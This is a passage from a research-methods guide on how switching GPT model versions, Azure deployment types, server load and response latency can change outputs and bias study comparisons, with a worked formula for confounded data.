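Answer length and tone vary between GPT models, and newer models don't always write longer answers. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) compared nine OpenAI models on the same prompts. GPT-4o's answers were about 13% longer than GPT-4's, but GPT-4.1's were about 11% shorter than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's answers were also less formal than GPT-4's, scoring 0.05 for formality compared with 0.22. If people or a model later rate the answers, these differences may affect the ratings even when the content is equally good.

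The requested response format can matter more than the model. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had two models simulate about 500 survey respondents and compared the results with real survey data. Depending on the format, the models either picked an answer or gave a probability for each option.

| Model | Average error, picking an answer | Average error, giving probabilities |
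|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.5 | 2.1 |

Moving to the newer model reduced the error by 1.8 points in the first answer format and 3.2 in the second. Changing the format reduced it by 5.9 points for one model and 7.3 for the other. A team that rewrites its answer format to suit a new model could easily credit the model with an improvement that came mostly from the format.

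### Coding and grading text

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of models from companies other than OpenAI, distinguishes three ways an upgrade can change the scores a model gives when it codes or grades text. The upgrade can raise or lower every score, change which texts score highest, or make the model give different texts the same score. After one upgrade, 93% of a Mistral model's scores for a set of proposals were the same number.

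The best recent evidence on GPT models comes from a study that used them as peer reviewers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models, including eight from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families, assess 24 papers under review at a machine learning conference. Every model used the same review form, which asks for a rating from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

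The GPT models voted to accept between 0% and 29% of the papers in every generation, whereas the share fell from 82% to 12% across five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. There was still a large drop within the GPT range, from 29% for GPT-6 Sol to 4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The GPT models also used very little of the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2.

Guo also asked each model where a paper ranked among all submissions. These rankings correlated at 0.57 to 0.80 between versions of Sol, 0.40 between the two versions of Terra, and 0.10 between the two versions of Luna. The Luna figure is imprecise because it is based on only 24 papers, but it is far below the 0.87 and 0.94 that Guo found when the same version of Claude Opus ranked the same papers twice. Different versions of Opus showed the reverse pattern. On 57 further papers, the February and September 2026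 versions differed by 44 percentage points in the share they accepted, but their rankings correlated at 0.73.

A change in level will therefore most damage studies that compare average scores before and after a switch, while a change in order will most damage those that correlate scores with something else. A more explicit prompt may not help. When Guo told two versions of Opus to accept roughly the top 30% of papers, they still differed by 79 points.

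Checking only how well a model's scores correlate with human scores can miss a change in how harshly it grades. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models, none of them GPT models, graded 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. All five upgrades changed how harsh the grading was, by up to 133 points out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays. Yet every model's scores on those essays correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56.

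Newer GPT models do not always agree more closely with human coders. *PragReST* (2026) compared three GPT models with three human annotators who had sorted a model's mistakes into five overlapping categories. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.614, GPT-4.1 scored 0.586 and GPT-5.5, the newest, scored 0.548. On a different task, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the human consensus 90% of the time and the newer GPT-5-mini 84%. The differences are modest and both tasks were narrow, but the results are enough to show that an upgrade may not improve the coding.

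### Mini models and full-size models

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it makes its mini and nano models, and it does not publish their sizes. A smaller model has fewer weights, which generally makes it cheaper and faster to run. A company can train one from scratch, remove parts of a larger model, or use distillation, which trains the small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. In one of its few specific statements, OpenAI said that it had optimised o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, for science and mathematics during pretraining, and that the model had less knowledge of other subjects.

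Every model also goes through later training on example answers and reward signals, which shapes its tone and when it refuses. Two models of different sizes can therefore differ in tone and refusals as well as knowledge, even if their names are similar.

#### Annotation

*TRACES* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label the steps in models' reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed across five runs with a kappa of 0.780, and its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.601. The two figures use slightly different versions of kappa, but the gap suggests that the two models disagreed more than random variation can explain.

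*MSQA* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade long answers to questions about materials science, then tried GPT-4o-mini to save money. The mini model often accepted long answers that were wrong and explanations that were vague or irrelevant. In one case it passed an answer that called a solid electrolyte an anode material, which GPT-4o had marked as an error. If one experimental condition produces longer answers than another, switching to GPT-4o-mini as the grader would favour the longer answers regardless of their quality.

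In *PragReST*, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly closer to the human annotators than the full-size GPT-4.1 was. This supports choosing a mini model for some projects, but a team that switched models halfway through would still get different labels.

#### Simulated respondents

*Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed similarly when simulating answers to a Chilean survey. On questions about trust, the best results matched the real answers more than 90% of the time.

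One difference between models shows up only when the survey is repeated. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave the same 30 simulated people a questionnaire 20 times with each model. It calculated an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between the simulated people stay the same across runs and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

| Model or group | Repeat reliability |
|---|---|
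| gpt-5.4 | 0.93 |
| Published figure for real respondents | 0.78 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.67 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.56 |

The full-size model was more consistent than real people, and the smaller models were less consistent. Switching from gpt-5.4 to the mini would weaken correlations between a simulated person's answers and other measures, even if the average answer stayed the same. A low consistency correlation alone doesn't show whether the answers vary more between runs or the simulated people resemble each other more.

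A model's answers can vary too little even when their average is correct. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini's answers were more concentrated on a few options than human answers were on 14 of 15 questions, although its average for life satisfaction was almost the same as the human one. About 20% of real respondents said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1% of the answers from the models in the study. A Gemini model was also more concentrated than people on 14 of the 15 questions, and the study did not include the full-size GPT-5, so the narrow range may come from using language models as respondents and have little to do with their size.

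Similar averages can also hide differences between models on particular topics. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports moral questionnaire scores for full-size, mini and nano models before further training. Their overall averages were close, at −0.14, −0.22 and −0.16, but their purity scores ranged from 0.23 for the full-size model to −0.06 for the nano. The spread within each model was about as large as that gap, so this is only weak evidence of a real difference.

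#### Conversation

There is less evidence about conversation, and most of it comes from single replies. In *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini wrote answers about 7% shorter than their full-size versions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.19 for warmth against 0.05 for GPT-4.1, while the two GPT-4o models scored almost the same (0.09 and 0.07). Size therefore affected tone differently in two neighbouring generations. A team studying empathy or persuasion can't assume that a mini model differs from the full-size version only in being less capable.

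### Replacing a non-reasoning model with a reasoning model

GPT-4o starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model, such as o3 or GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, first generates reasoning tokens that the API normally hides. Switching between the two kinds of model changes how answers are produced, and some of a study's existing settings may stop working or have a different effect.

#### Empty answers

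Hidden reasoning counts towards an answer's token limit. If the reasoning reaches the limit first, the answer comes back empty or cut short.

A token limit that was too low for a reasoning model probably explains an odd result in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*. The average answer length was 1,018 for GPT-4o, 45 for GPT-5-mini and 8 for GPT-5, and both GPT-5 models scored exactly zero for warmth and formality. The paper interprets these differences as a change of personality that matches users' complaints.

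*IatroBench* (2026) measured how much medical information models leave out when answering laypeople and physicians, and empty answers reversed the direction of the result. GPT-4o gave no empty answers, and laypeople got worse information than physicians. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, physicians got worse information because so many answers to them were empty. Of GPT-5.2's 86 empty answers, 85 had used the entire 2,048-token limit, as had all 14 of GPT-5.4's. The size of the gap for GPT-4o is uncertain because it was tested with only one run per question. But a team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and scored empty answers as omissions would have concluded that the model now withheld information from physicians.

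#### Effort and prompts

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, with values such as "none", "low" and "high", that influences how much they reason. GPT-4o has no equivalent, so a team switching from it to one of these models has to choose a value or accept the default. The choice may not always matter much. Guo tested this on Claude Opus 5.5, which gave 21 of 24 papers the same rating at medium effort as at a much higher setting.

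Some models also determine whether to use reasoning on each request. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that used reasoning in 59% of repeated requests in June and in all of them under a later configuration. The effort setting influences the amount of reasoning but does not fix it, so a log that records only the setting does not show how much reasoning took place.

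Instructions about reasoning can lose their effect too. A study might compare a prompt that says "think step by step" with one that asks for an immediate answer. GPT-4o reliably works through the problem only with the first prompt. A reasoning model may do so with both, which would shrink the difference between the conditions. The instruction had already stopped working in the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, which reasoned with neither prompt.

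#### Sampling settings

Teams that switch to GPT-5 can no longer set the temperature, which can change results even if the new model has the same underlying answer probabilities as the old one. Suppose the old model answered "yes" 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. A new model with the same underlying probabilities that always samples at a temperature of 1 would answer "yes" 80% of the time. Teams that had set the temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable will probably need to collect several answers per prompt from the new model.

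#### Accuracy and errors

Reasoning models don't always code text better than other models. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) compared o1-mini with GPT-4o on seven sets of biomedical text. GPT-4o scored 0.03 to 0.17 higher on all seven by F1, which combines how many of the right items a model finds with how many of its findings are right. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1-mini is also a small model and GPT-4o had an extra prompting step that the authors considered unnecessary for a reasoning model.

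Models with similar accuracy can make different errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) examined the texts that GPT-4o and o3-mini classified differently from human annotators. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on 31 texts and o3-mini on 35. These came to 46 distinct texts, so the models shared 20 disagreements and the other 26 were specific to one model. A team that switched between the models would see a small change in accuracy and could miss that more than half of the disagreements were specific to one model. Not all of the disagreements were model errors, as the study attributes 13 of GPT-4o's and 10 of o3-mini's to incorrect human labels.

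The models can also err in opposite directions. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people and models marked errors in the same texts. GPT-4o marked 258 errors in a set where one person had marked 176 and another 154, and it often gave a nonsensical reason. The reasoning model o3-mini marked far too few, although most of those it marked were real errors. If a team used GPT-4o to count errors before a training course and o3-mini to count them afterwards, the writers would appear to have improved even if the course had no effect.

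## Can region, server load or response time change results when the version is fixed?

Even with a fixed snapshot, the hardware that runs the model and the number of other requests it is handling can change individual answers, although there is no convincing evidence that they change a GPT model's average behaviour. Response time can affect how human participants judge an answer even when the words are the same. It can also determine which answers reach the dataset.

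### Where Azure processes a request

As of May 2026, Microsoft offered these main deployment types on Azure:

| Where the model may run | Shared capacity, pay per token | Reserved capacity | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Azure region that has the model | Global Standard | Global Provisioned | Global Batch |
| Anywhere in the US or EU data zone | Data Zone Standard | Data Zone Provisioned | Data Zone Batch |
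| One region | Standard | Regional Provisioned | Not offered |

With a global or data-zone deployment, Azure sends each request to an available data centre. Stored data stay in the geography the customer chose, but the model may run elsewhere. "GPT-4o, Sweden Central" in a methods section therefore identifies where the model ran only if the deployment type was Standard or Regional Provisioned. With Data Zone Standard, the model could have run in any of nine European countries, and Microsoft may add regions without notice. With Global Standard, which Microsoft calls a common starting point for most workloads, it could have run on another continent.

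A team may therefore collect answers from several regions in one afternoon without changing its settings. Moving a Global Standard deployment to another region, on the other hand, may not change where its requests go.

Shared capacity makes response times less predictable, especially for customers who send a lot of requests. Reserved capacity guarantees a certain throughput and keeps response times more consistent. Batch deployments are designed to finish jobs within 24 hours but can take longer, so researchers can't tell from the submission time when the model ran.

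According to Microsoft, all deployment types can perform "the exact same inference operations" but differ substantially in billing, scale and performance. This means they offer the same functions, but it doesn't guarantee that two of them will return the same text.

### How identical requests get different answers

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then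 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers group requests from different users into batches to use their chips efficiently. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains, changing the batch size changes how the chip divides its calculations, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. Users can't see or control the size of the batch their request joins.

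Most rounding differences have no visible effect because one possible next token is much more probable than the others. They matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Given the same prompt on a different configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so at temperature zero the two answers diverged at this word.

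One changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different answers, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd (Chugh, *Batch-Invariant Kernels*). When the company removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. It concluded that varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic (quoted in Willison, 2025, *11th September 2025*).

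Providers could prevent batch size from affecting results, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own method, compared with 61.5% for the original one. Even with the effect of batch size removed, results can differ between types of chip.

### How much answers vary at temperature zero

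In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, a number that is supposed to make random choices repeatable. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs of the same task.

Their paper also mentions a gap of up to 70 points, which is easy to misread. No two runs differed by that much. To get the best possible score, the authors counted a question as correct if the model got it right in any of the ten runs. For the worst possible score, they counted it as correct only if the model got it right in all ten. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), gives these figures for GPT-4o when the prompt included worked examples:

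| Task | Right in at least one run | Median run | Right in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Public relations | 80.0% | 76.4% | 73.6% | 92.7% |
| Professional accounting | 89.0% | 74.5% | 57.8% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 88.0% | 69.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o was right in some runs and wrong in others on 44 of the 100 mathematics questions, and it did not produce the same text in all ten runs for any of them. On the navigation task, its chosen answers hardly changed, although it repeated its text exactly for only 46% of the questions. Across the five models, results were less stable when answers were longer, so a study that asks for a single letter will probably have less of this variation than one that asks for an essay.

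The researchers could not see inside the hosted services, so they could only guess at the cause, but two of their side tests fit the shared-server explanation. A small Llama model run on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations gave identical answers every time. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more stable, perhaps because the provider did not mix their requests with other customers'. Reserved capacity might have a similar effect, but this has yet to be shown.

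Yuan and colleagues ran four open models themselves, so they could control the hardware. They tested 12 configurations, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. On 30 competition mathematics problems at temperature zero, the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations was 9.2 and 4.6 percentage points for the two reasoning models, and 1.7 and 1.9 for the other two. With only 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models.

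Switching from BF16 to FP32, a 32-bit format with smaller rounding errors, removed almost all the variation, which is good evidence that rounding caused it. However, the models tested had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and Azure does not disclose which number format it uses for GPT models, so the figures can't be transferred to GPT.

In the closest test of GPT on Azure, Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, asked gpt-4.1-nano 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero, with answers of at most 32 tokens. They then looked for the temperature at which two small models on their own machines varied by the same amount. The best matches were 0.05 and 0.10, so they estimated that the Azure model behaved as if its temperature were about 0.075.

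At that temperature, the model would still pick a token with an 80% probability over one with 20% practically every time. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, it would pick the more likely token only about 63% of the time. The hidden randomness therefore mainly affects prompts where the top tokens are almost equally likely. Messina and Scotta also tested Claude Sonnet 4 through Amazon's service and got identical answers every time, though on only 30 questions.

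### Do regions differ systematically?

These experiments measure how often answers change, but a comparison between conditions is biased only if the changes favour one condition. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish between identical outputs every time and a stable distribution of outputs. Most behavioural studies need only a stable distribution. If a service returns different texts but the share of "yes" answers stays at 60%, the study has more noise but no bias.

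Rounding differences between chips should mostly add noise. Across hundreds of different prompts, there is no obvious reason why one type of chip would break near-ties in favour of generosity or prejudice. At temperature 1 these differences matter even less, because a shift in a token's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% barely changes how often the service draws it. Repeating a single prompt at temperature zero is riskier. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely for that prompt, one region's hardware could nearly always produce "yes" and another's "no". Five hundred repetitions in each region would then look like overwhelming evidence of a difference.

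In the OpenAI forum post *Deterministically different responses when calling 3.5-turbo from different locations*, a user reported sending GPT-3.5 Turbo the same prompt from a laptop and a cloud machine, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. The answer differed between the two locations but was the same every time within each. OpenAI returned the same system configuration identifier in both places. Nobody in the discussion could confirm the cause, and the test used only one prompt, so it doesn't measure average behaviour.

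Regions could also differ in the software around the model. In *How to explain the difference of behavior of Content filters*, an Azure customer reported that a filter worked in Sweden Central but never triggered in two other regions, despite identical settings, and that the same problem occurred in two subscriptions. The field name for the filter results also differed between regions, so they may have been running different versions of the filter software. In a study of offensive language, such a difference could change the results far more than rounding.

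There appears to be no published controlled comparison of a GPT model across regions. Messina and Scotta suggest region and time of day as factors to measure but did not vary either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the nearest large study, covers open models that several companies host. It found that speed, maximum prompt length and error handling differed between hosts offering the same named model, but it did not test whether the answers were equally good.

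### Does GPT-4o do better at certain times of day?

*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic on the service it studied was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time, and lower overnight and at weekends. If the extra server load affected quality as well as speed, a condition run on Monday afternoon could score differently from one run on Sunday night.

Tschisgale and Wulff used their repeated physics question to test this. They suspected that a busy provider might save computing power by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed version of the model, either of which could make answers worse. They had no evidence that OpenAI does so.

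The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and asked which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were true. GPT-4o got a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. The team called OpenAI's API from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and averaged each set of ten scores. This gave 702 time points, nine of which the team filled in after a technical failure.

There was no significant long-term trend. This is reassuring for teams that use a dated snapshot, but the result comes from a single question, and the fixed snapshot in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* did drift.

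Tschisgale and Wulff then looked for cycles using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. Six waves stood out, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the averaged scores to these cycles. The six waves added together had a range of 0.139 from lowest to highest point, on the scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that GPT-4o's performance follows a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

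Their own figures give reason to doubt this. Even if nothing about the model changed, averages of ten scores would vary by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.260 for single scores, the expected variance of the averages is

$$\frac{0.260^2}{10} \approx 0.0068$$

The paper does not give the actual variance of the averages, but it can be worked out. The six peaks have a combined power of 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total, the total is

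$$\frac{0.00139}{0.203} \approx 0.0069$$

The averages therefore varied almost exactly as much as ten random draws from an unchanging distribution would. If the cycles were real and as large as reported, the total should have been about 0.0080. The small excess over 0.0068 would correspond to real changes in the average score with a standard deviation of about 0.01, though given the uncertainty in this estimate, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03.

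The significance test is also too lenient. The authors shuffled the series 1,000 times and, for each frequency, set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. They tested about 87 frequencies but did not adjust the threshold for testing that many. Pure noise would produce about four significant frequencies on average, and six or more roughly a quarter of the time if the frequencies were independent.

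The peaks also don't fit the proposed rhythm very well. There is no peak at 24 hours. The authors argue that a daily cycle whose strength varies over the week should instead produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. They found the first, but the other was at 30.9 hours, which they attribute to limited resolution. They explain the 9.6-hour peak as a 12-hour cycle whose strength also varies over the week, but by the same formula that cycle should produce peaks at 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

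The swing of 0.139 has the same weakness, because the curve was built from peaks selected for being large. It is also the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points, so scores at two randomly chosen times would usually differ by much less. The study does not rule out a small daily or weekly effect, but it should not be cited as proof that GPT-4o is 14 percentage points better at some times than at others.

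A smaller test had a similar result. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, but its average performance stayed fairly stable. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the authors considered normal fluctuation.

### Response time as part of the treatment

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. In a chat, the delay before the first word appears is often more noticeable than the total time. Server load and the length of the answer affect both. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured response times for GPT-4o and several other models and found that longer answers tended to take more time. For a program that codes interview passages, a delay matters only if the program stops waiting for the answer. People talking to the model,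 however, may react to the delay itself.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned 240 people to a chat with GPT-4o in which the first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend.

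The delay had no clear effect on how people used the chat, including how often they wrote new prompts or copied text. However, those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, but some who had long waits became frustrated or doubted that the system was reliable.

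Spoken conversation gives a different result. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to nine characters in virtual reality. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays lowered ratings of engagement and competence, and people found delays beyond 4 seconds harder to tolerate. A thinking gesture combined with a phrase like "Hmm, let's see" helped, whereas a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference.

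Earlier research that Maslych and colleagues review helps to explain the contrast. In spoken conversation between people, the gap between turns averages less than a second, faster replies signal a stronger social connection, and silences of more than four seconds can suggest that communication has broken down. People using text chatbots, however, tend to prefer a short delay to an instant reply because it seems more realistic, but the same delay could make a voice assistant seem broken.

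The effect of a change in speed therefore depends on the study. Suppose a team compares a friendly chatbot with a neutral one and collects the friendly chatbot's data during busy hours. In a text chat, participants might rate the friendly chatbot as more thoughtful partly because it replied more slowly. OpenAI's speed increase for GPT-5.2 could have made a chatbot seem less thoughtful partway through a study.

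Long waits may also make participants leave. Maslych and colleagues cite research on web applications in which satisfaction fell sharply once responses took more than 12 seconds, and users often gave up. If one condition is slower and impatient people drop out of it, the remaining participants will be more patient than those in the other condition, even though the team assigned people at random.

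### Answers lost to timeouts

Programs usually stop waiting for a response after a set time, called a timeout. Long answers are the most likely to be lost because they take longer to generate. Suppose a script waits 30 seconds and the model produces 50 tokens a second. Ignoring the delay before the first token, answers of up to 1,500 tokens will arrive in time. If heavy load halves the speed, the limit falls to 750 tokens. The answers in the dataset are then shorter on average, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

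*Late but Valuable* (2026) found that server load can severely affect results when answers have a deadline. It compared a model's reasoning answers with fast answers that did not use reasoning. About 79% of the reasoning answers were valid and on time with 8 requests running at once, but only 1.4% were with 56. The fast answers always met the deadline, although their average arrival time rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds. Lateness was the only problem with almost all of the late answers.

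The experiment used a deliberately strict deadline and a heavily loaded server, so ordinary studies will usually lose far fewer answers. But even small losses can cause bias if they fall mainly on one condition. A prompt that asks for detailed reasons will produce longer answers than one that asks for a quick decision, so it will time out more often. The answers that finish in time will probably be to the easier questions, which could make detailed reasoning look more accurate than it is.

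Automatic retries can hide the problem. If a script repeats each request until an answer arrives in time, it replaces every long answer that timed out with a shorter or faster one. Neither condition will then have missing answers, even if the script discarded hundreds of answers in one condition and none in the other.

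## When does a switch bias a comparison?

A switch biases a comparison when the old and new deployments behave differently and one condition gets a larger share of its data from the new deployment than another does. But a team first has to decide what its claim is about, because a switch that invalidates one study may be part of what another is meant to measure.

### A claim about a snapshot or a product

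If a team claims that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shares more money with poor players, answers from any other model are not evidence for that claim, even if the team spreads them evenly across conditions. Now suppose the claim is that students who used ChatGPT this autumn learned more than students who did not. Those students probably used several models, so a study that kept one model fixed could have tested a product that few students were still using by December.

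Guidance on experiments tends to favour keeping the same model version throughout a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study as a threat to internal validity and recommends pinning the version. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the tested system changes materially, although a team can often reuse its task definitions and scoring procedures. *CNS-Obsidian* (2025) compared a neurosurgery model with GPT-4o in a randomised trial and used the same version of the neurosurgery model throughout, even though other tests suggested that a longer-trained version might know more.

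However, such results go out of date. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, point out that a trial can remain valid for the version it studied while becoming less informative about the version schools now use. They call an AI tutor a "moving intervention". In their view, not every update creates a new intervention, because the underlying model may change while the type of feedback and the teaching aim stay the same.

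Some studies include a switch on purpose. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models helped novices. When Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, the researchers let participants use it to simulate real-world conditions. Only 11% did, and the researchers found no significant impact on the results, though they still list the change as a limitation. How people use a product can also change. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a two-week experiment that covers routine debugging with a coding agent, but users later adopt the agent for moving code to a new system.

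A claim about a product should name the period it covers, and the mix of versions in the study should resemble what users encountered in that period. A team whose script falls back to a mini model when its quota runs out can't justify the resulting mix this way, because its own code produced it. The claim must also define the treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers several treatments because breastfeeding can last for different lengths of time and may or may not be combined with other food. "Using ChatGPT" similarly covers several treatments.

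Even for a product claim, the comparison between conditions has to be fair, so each condition needs a similar mix of versions.

### Calculating the bias

Let $m$ be the average outcome for condition A on the old deployment, and $t$ the true effect of condition B compared with A on that deployment. The new deployment shifts the outcome by $d$ in condition A. In condition B it shifts the outcome by $d + g$, where $g$ is the amount by which the new deployment changes the effect. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each condition's data that come from the new deployment, the averages are

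$$\text{A} = m + d\,p_A \qquad\qquad \text{B} = m + t + (d + g)\,p_B$$

and the observed difference is

$$\text{B} - \text{A} = t + d\,(p_B - p_A) + g\,p_B$$

If the effect is the same on both deployments, $g$ is zero and the bias is $d(p_B - p_A)$. This bias is zero if the deployments behave alike or if both conditions have the same share of data from the new deployment.

In the following example, the model refuses 30% of requests on the old deployment and 50% on the new one, regardless of condition, so the true effect of condition is zero.

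| Condition | Refusals, old deployment | Refusals, new deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 300 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

The formula gives the same answer as the totals: the shift is 20 points and the shares are 0.25 and 0.75, so the false difference is 20 × 0.5 = 10 points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{400} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

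or about 3.4 points. A standard test would give a p-value of about 0.004, and the team would probably report that condition B makes the model refuse more often.

The bias does not depend on sample size, so collecting more data in the same proportions would not reduce it. With 4,000 answers per condition, the expected difference would still be 10 points, but the standard error would fall to about 1.1.

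The same switch can hide a real effect. If condition B reduced refusals by 10 points on both deployments, the two totals would be equal. If it reduced them by 5 points, the totals would show a 5-point increase, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that changes in who reviewed an AI agent's work hid a meaningful improvement in the agent.

If a team's logs record which model gave each answer, the team can usually calculate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from them, even when it does not know $d$. Suppose a quota fallback sent 5% of control requests and 15% of treatment requests to a mini model. The bias is a tenth of the difference between the models, or 2 points if they differ by 20 points. A bias of that size may not matter to a study that finds a 30-point effect, but it would matter to one that finds a 3-point effect.

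### Balanced and confounded data

The table below applies the formula to three ways of dividing the data. The last column uses the refusal example, in which $t$ and $g$ are zero.

| Data | Share of A on new deployment | Share of B on new deployment | Observed difference | False difference in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | $t + 0.5g$ | 0 points |
| Partly confounded | 25% | 75% | $t + 0.5d + 0.75g$ | 10 points |
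| Fully confounded | 0% | 100% | $t + d + g$ | 20 points |

A

 comparison is balanced when each deployment supplies the same share of the data in both conditions, even if that share is not 50%. Geneticists face the same problem when they process samples in batches. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* shows that in a balanced design, the estimated difference between groups is the same whether or not the analysis includes batch as a variable. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* notes that the batches still add variation, which makes real effects harder to detect.

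With partly confounded data, the team can still compare A and B within each deployment. In the refusal example, both conditions have a rate of 30% in one deployment and 50% in the other, so the false effect disappears. With fully confounded data, the team can't make this comparison because each deployment ran only one condition. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* describes the equivalent problem in genetics, where researchers can't tell a batch difference from a biological one if each batch contains only one group.

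Buhule, Minster and colleagues made this mistake and then tested how much it mattered in *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (2014). They compared chemical marks on the DNA of 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men. They put the obese men's samples on the laboratory chips first and the lean men's afterwards, so the two groups were on separate chips. Before any correction for chip effects, 25,650 of about 470,000 sites appeared to differ between the groups. A statistical correction made things worse, raising the number to 94,191.

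The result looked promising enough for a conference abstract, but the team was uneasy about the number of sites and the layout of the chips. The team ran a second study of 92 men from the same population, spread both groups evenly across the chips, and found no sites that differed. The men in the second study were slightly younger, but the team thought this was unlikely to explain such a large change.

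#### Reusing an earlier control condition

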